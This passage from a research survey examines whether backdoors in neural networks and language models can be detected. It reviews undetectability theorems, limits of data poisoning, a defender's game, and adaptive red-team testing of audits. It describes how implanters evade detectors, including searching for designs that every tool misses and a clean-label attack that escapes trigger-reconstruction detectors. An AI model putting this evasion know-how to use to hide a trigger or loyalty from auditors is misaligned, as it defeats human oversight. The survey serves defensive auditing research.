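Later theorems cover more kinds of model, each under its own conditions. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) cover networks trained by any method, provided that the developer obfuscates the finished network before releasing it. Their form of obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it came from. They extend the construction to language models under a further assumption about hiding messages in text, and call their constructions purely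 theoretical. An auditor can also simply refuse any model that arrives obfuscated.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to current practice, with a theorem about pre-trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. An auditor who held the original model could presumably see that someone had changed it, but couldn't efficiently tell the backdoored model from a copy of the original with harmless random noise added to its weights. In experiments, three existing detectors also did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The tampering lowered accuracy by up to about 8 percentage points, which a careful buyer might notice.

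In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove a stronger form of undetectability that holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. Their networks can be deep, but the first layer must be random and frozen, and it must compress n input numbers into m, where m is much smaller than n. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the tester's advantage is at most about √(m/n), or 1% if the layer compresses a million numbers into a hundred. The backdoor key produces, for any input, a very different input that gets nearly the same output. That could help someone disguise a harmful file, but it is very different from a hidden instruction to sabotage code.

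| Theorem | What the tester sees | Models covered | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | Inputs and outputs | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | Weights and training data | One hidden layer with random weights | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Weights | Any network that the developer obfuscates | One-way functions and this kind of obfuscation exist |
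| Choudhary and colleagues | Weights | Pre-trained image classifiers, compared with noisy copies | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer | None |

None of the full-access theorems covers a language model that a developer trained in the usual way and released unmodified. Proving that a tampered model looks like an honestly trained one requires knowing what honestly trained models look like. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), a proof for modern networks would probably require a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, which nobody has.

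### What an implanter can hide through data alone

Someone who only supplies training data has fewer ways to hide a backdoor than someone who controls the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies poisoning in which the rule for recognising a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples. If training installs the rule, it has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. A rule too hard to learn can't get into the model this way.

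Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on the number at one secret position in a list, the backdoored models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret random weight for every position, both sets of models stayed at chance. The backdoored models had memorised many of their poisoned examples without learning a rule they could apply to new ones.

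The theorem is about working out a trigger rule, not discovering that a model has a backdoor. The defender also needs labelled examples of the trigger, and a real auditor may have none. Kaneko tried to get them with an existing trigger-search method, for triggers made of several strings that must all appear. This worked for up to eight strings, but the defender usually failed with ten.

The malware attacks fall outside the theorem because clean-label poisoning introduces the trigger through altered files rather than false labels. But their triggers are short lists of feature values, so a defender who somehow obtained labelled examples could probably learn them easily.

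### A game that the defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. The defender doesn't have to judge a whole model in advance, only whether one particular input is the trigger. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f from an agreed class.
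2. Chance picks an input x* from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class, which must give a different answer from f on x* but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender sees a full description of the function. With unlimited computing power, the best probability of winning that the defender can be sure of is roughly

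1 − c × d × ε

and never less than one half, where c is a constant. The d stands for the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. If d is 1,000, the defender nearly always catches a backdoor that affects one input in a million, but may do no better than guessing if it affects one in a hundred.

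A rarer backdoor is easier to catch because, in a limited class of functions, one that follows a simple pattern everywhere except at a single point is unusual. The defender takes many small samples of the function's answers, predicts from each sample what the answer to the suspect input should be, and takes a majority vote. Few of the samples contain an altered answer, so the vote usually gives the original one. If the function's answer differs from the vote, the defender flags the input.

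The attacker has to accept a random trigger because the game would otherwise be hopeless for the defender. An attacker who chose the trigger could design both functions around it so that each looked like a tampered version of the other.

A defender with limited computing power can still protect any efficiently learnable class of functions. Christiano and colleagues prove that such a defender cannot protect the class of all circuits of reasonable size, if one-way functions and the kind of obfuscation described above exist. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, which suggests that no efficient method could protect every network an attacker might construct.

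Their defence for decision trees is closer to what an interpretability tool does. It counts the yes-or-no tests the tree applied to an input before reaching its answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a rare exception can only be at the end of a long chain of tests, so a long chain is suspicious. This doesn't transfer directly to LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many trees and works on files that are far from uniformly random.

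This method, looking for a component that is idle except when the trigger appears, can miss backdoors in other models. Thomas Read found a counterexample, a logical formula with a hidden exception for a single input. On random inputs, every component of the formula receives each possible combination of signals at least one-eighth of the time, so none of them looks idle.

### Why the proofs leave language models open

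The undetectability theorems apply to models built with unusual care, while the known implants in language models come from ordinary training on poisoned or specially written data. Nobody has proved that those implants are undetectable to someone with the weights, or that an auditor can find them.

Christiano and colleagues' positive results don't guarantee that an audit will catch an implanter who knows its tools, because a real implanter chooses the trigger and language models don't belong to any class known to be efficiently learnable. Their game is also closer to monitoring a model in use than to auditing it before release. They chose that task partly because the 2022 theorems had shown that judging a whole model can be impossible.

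Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, show that an audit has to assume something about the implanter. They prove that no detector can work against every attacker unless there are very few possible training examples. This holds even if the detector sees the whole training set and knows exactly how clean data is distributed. The training set a detector needs grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible examples. With 40 yes-or-no features, there are about a trillion possible examples, so the detector would need about a million training examples. With 80 features, it would need about a trillion. The result doesn't apply to detectors that make assumptions about the attack, but an implanter can try to violate those assumptions.

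A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that adds numbers but gets some sums wrong. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program add x + u and y − u, which have the same sum as x and y. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. Whoever planted the errors can't control which sums the program is given. The proofs work when the correct answers follow a fairly simple pattern, such as a linear function, and nobody has a comparable description of the answers a language model ought to give.

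### Testing against people who know the defence

Without a proof, an auditor has to rely on tests. An adaptive test lets the attacker study the defence and design an attack to beat it. Running a new defence against older attacks is a much weaker test. Liu and Zou's check on written explanations, for example, did far worse once the attackers knew about it.

*SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. About 58% of them considered an adaptive attacker, and the share was higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). The introduction says researchers almost never test defences against adaptive attackers, which contradicts the review's own count. But the count does not measure how hard the attackers tried, and a weak adaptive attack can make a defence look safer than it is.

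Other common practices also make defences look better than they are. More than 73% of the papers used one of two collections of tiny images, and only nine of the 183 reported how stealthy their test attacks were. Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments on image classifiers. On the largest dataset, one defence reduced the attack success rate to 1% or less and kept the model accurate. The others generally let attacks through or ruined the model's accuracy. Most of the defences therefore failed against standard attacks that hadn't been adapted to evade them. However, the experiments used each defence's default settings, and Abad and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning might have helped.

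To test an audit of a language model, a separate team that can run the audit's tools should try to build implants that evade it. The auditors should then examine the implanted models mixed with clean ones, without knowing which are which. This requires people who understand both the implants and the tools, and each attempt may require training another model. Publishing the team's successful designs could help real implanters, but withholding them makes the test harder for outsiders to check. If the team fails, the reason may be a strong audit or a weak team. Reporting the team's time, budget and access at least lets readers judge how serious the attempt was.

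### How much three tools add

If three tools each miss 20% of implants, the share that all three miss is 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) when their misses are independent, and 20% when they all miss the same implants.

Even a partial overlap in what the tools miss can account for most of the implants that escape all of them. Suppose each of three tools misses 20% of implants, half of those misses are implants that escape all three, and the other misses are independent. Then 10% of implants escape all three tools because of the shared weakness and about 0.1% by coincidence, for a total of about 10.1%.

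An adaptive implanter looks for one design that every tool misses. An implanter who can run all three tools can discard the designs they catch and keep trying, so the 0.8% indicates only how long the search might take.

Abad and colleagues found such an overlap when they tried three detectors on image classifiers. Successful versions of two attacks were detectable in several kinds of model, but a clean-label attack called Narcissus evaded the detectors wherever it worked. All three detectors try to reconstruct the trigger, so a shared weakness isn't surprising.

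Auditors can measure the overlap by running every tool on the same implants and reporting the share that escape them all. To show with 95% confidence that this share is below 0.8%, they would need about 370 independent implants, even if the tools caught every one. *AuditBench* has 56 models, and an audit that found the hidden behaviour in all of them could still have a true miss rate of about 5%. These figures apply only to implants like the ones tested.

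### Keeping some tools secret

If the implanter has only two of the three tools, the third may still catch the implant. It catches 80% of the implants that pass the first two if the tools' errors are independent, but none if its errors overlap completely with theirs. Keeping a tool secret therefore helps most when it works differently from the public ones.

A defence in the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues adds random noise to many copies of an input and averages the model's answers. This cancels any backdoor that relies on small enough changes to the input. The amount of noise has to stay secret, because an attacker who knows it can prepare a backdoor that uses larger changes.

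Cryptographers usually object to keeping tools secret in this way. Kerckhoffs's principle, which Kaneko's analysis follows, is to assume that the opponent knows everything about the system except the key. Tools leak, and an insider may already have them. Outside researchers also can't check a secret tool, so the public would have to take the auditor's word that it works.

As a compromise, auditors can publish the method but draw some of its settings at random for each audit, as Xu and colleagues did with some success for MNTD. Auditors would also have to limit how often a developer can resubmit a model, because every verdict reveals something about the hidden settings. This limit would make it harder for an honest developer to find out why a model failed.

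### Detection at different strengths

A detection rate depends heavily on which implants the testers made. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) reports that detectors did well on backdoors trained with moderate intensity but poorly when the training was unusually aggressive or gentle. One detector's accuracy fell from 100% to 0% on one dataset.

Suppose an audit catches 95% of implants that work nine times in ten, but only 30% of those that work one time in ten. A test with equal numbers of each would give a detection rate of 62.5%, which describes neither group. Reporting the rates separately would show the implanter's choice between a strong implant that the audit will probably find and a weak one that it will probably miss. Auditors should record both how intensively a backdoor was trained and how often it works, because these are different measures.

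Audit evaluations should also report false alarms at the same settings. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all defences are evaluated only on backdoored models, which makes it impossible to know how often they would flag a clean one.

Testing at several strengths multiplies the number of models to train, and strength isn't always easy to define. For a fixed trigger, the attack success rate is an adequate measure. A hidden loyalty is harder to measure because it might appear in a few kinds of conversation and have a serious effect in only one. Even a backdoor that rarely works may be good enough for someone who can try it thousands of times.

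### Checking where the model came from

In all the full-access theorems, the implanter controls more than the training data, such as the weights or the random numbers. Kaneko's result shows that an implanter can't hide a trigger rule as thoroughly through labels alone. Reliable records of how a model was made could therefore rule out some of the worst cases, even if no tool could detect them in the finished model. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the training process and its data might let a defender find a trigger despite obfuscation.

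Checking the training data can also work when examining the model doesn't. Screening a sample of training conversations revealed signs of the secret loyalty that black-box audits had missed, and the 2024 clustering defence stopped the blended malware trigger. But data checks can fail too, and a few hundred poisoned documents are very hard to find in a large language model's pretraining data.

An auditor also needs to check records of the training run. In principle, a company can prove mathematically that it ran an agreed method on agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors would pass that check, because the company tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The auditor would have to supply those numbers or get proof that they were truly random. Producing such proofs takes considerably more computing than the training itself, and they don't help a customer who relies on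 the company's expertise to design the training method.

Someone who downloads only a model's weights can't make any of these checks. Goldwasser and colleagues advise anyone using a classifier from an untrusted source to assume it could contain a backdoor.
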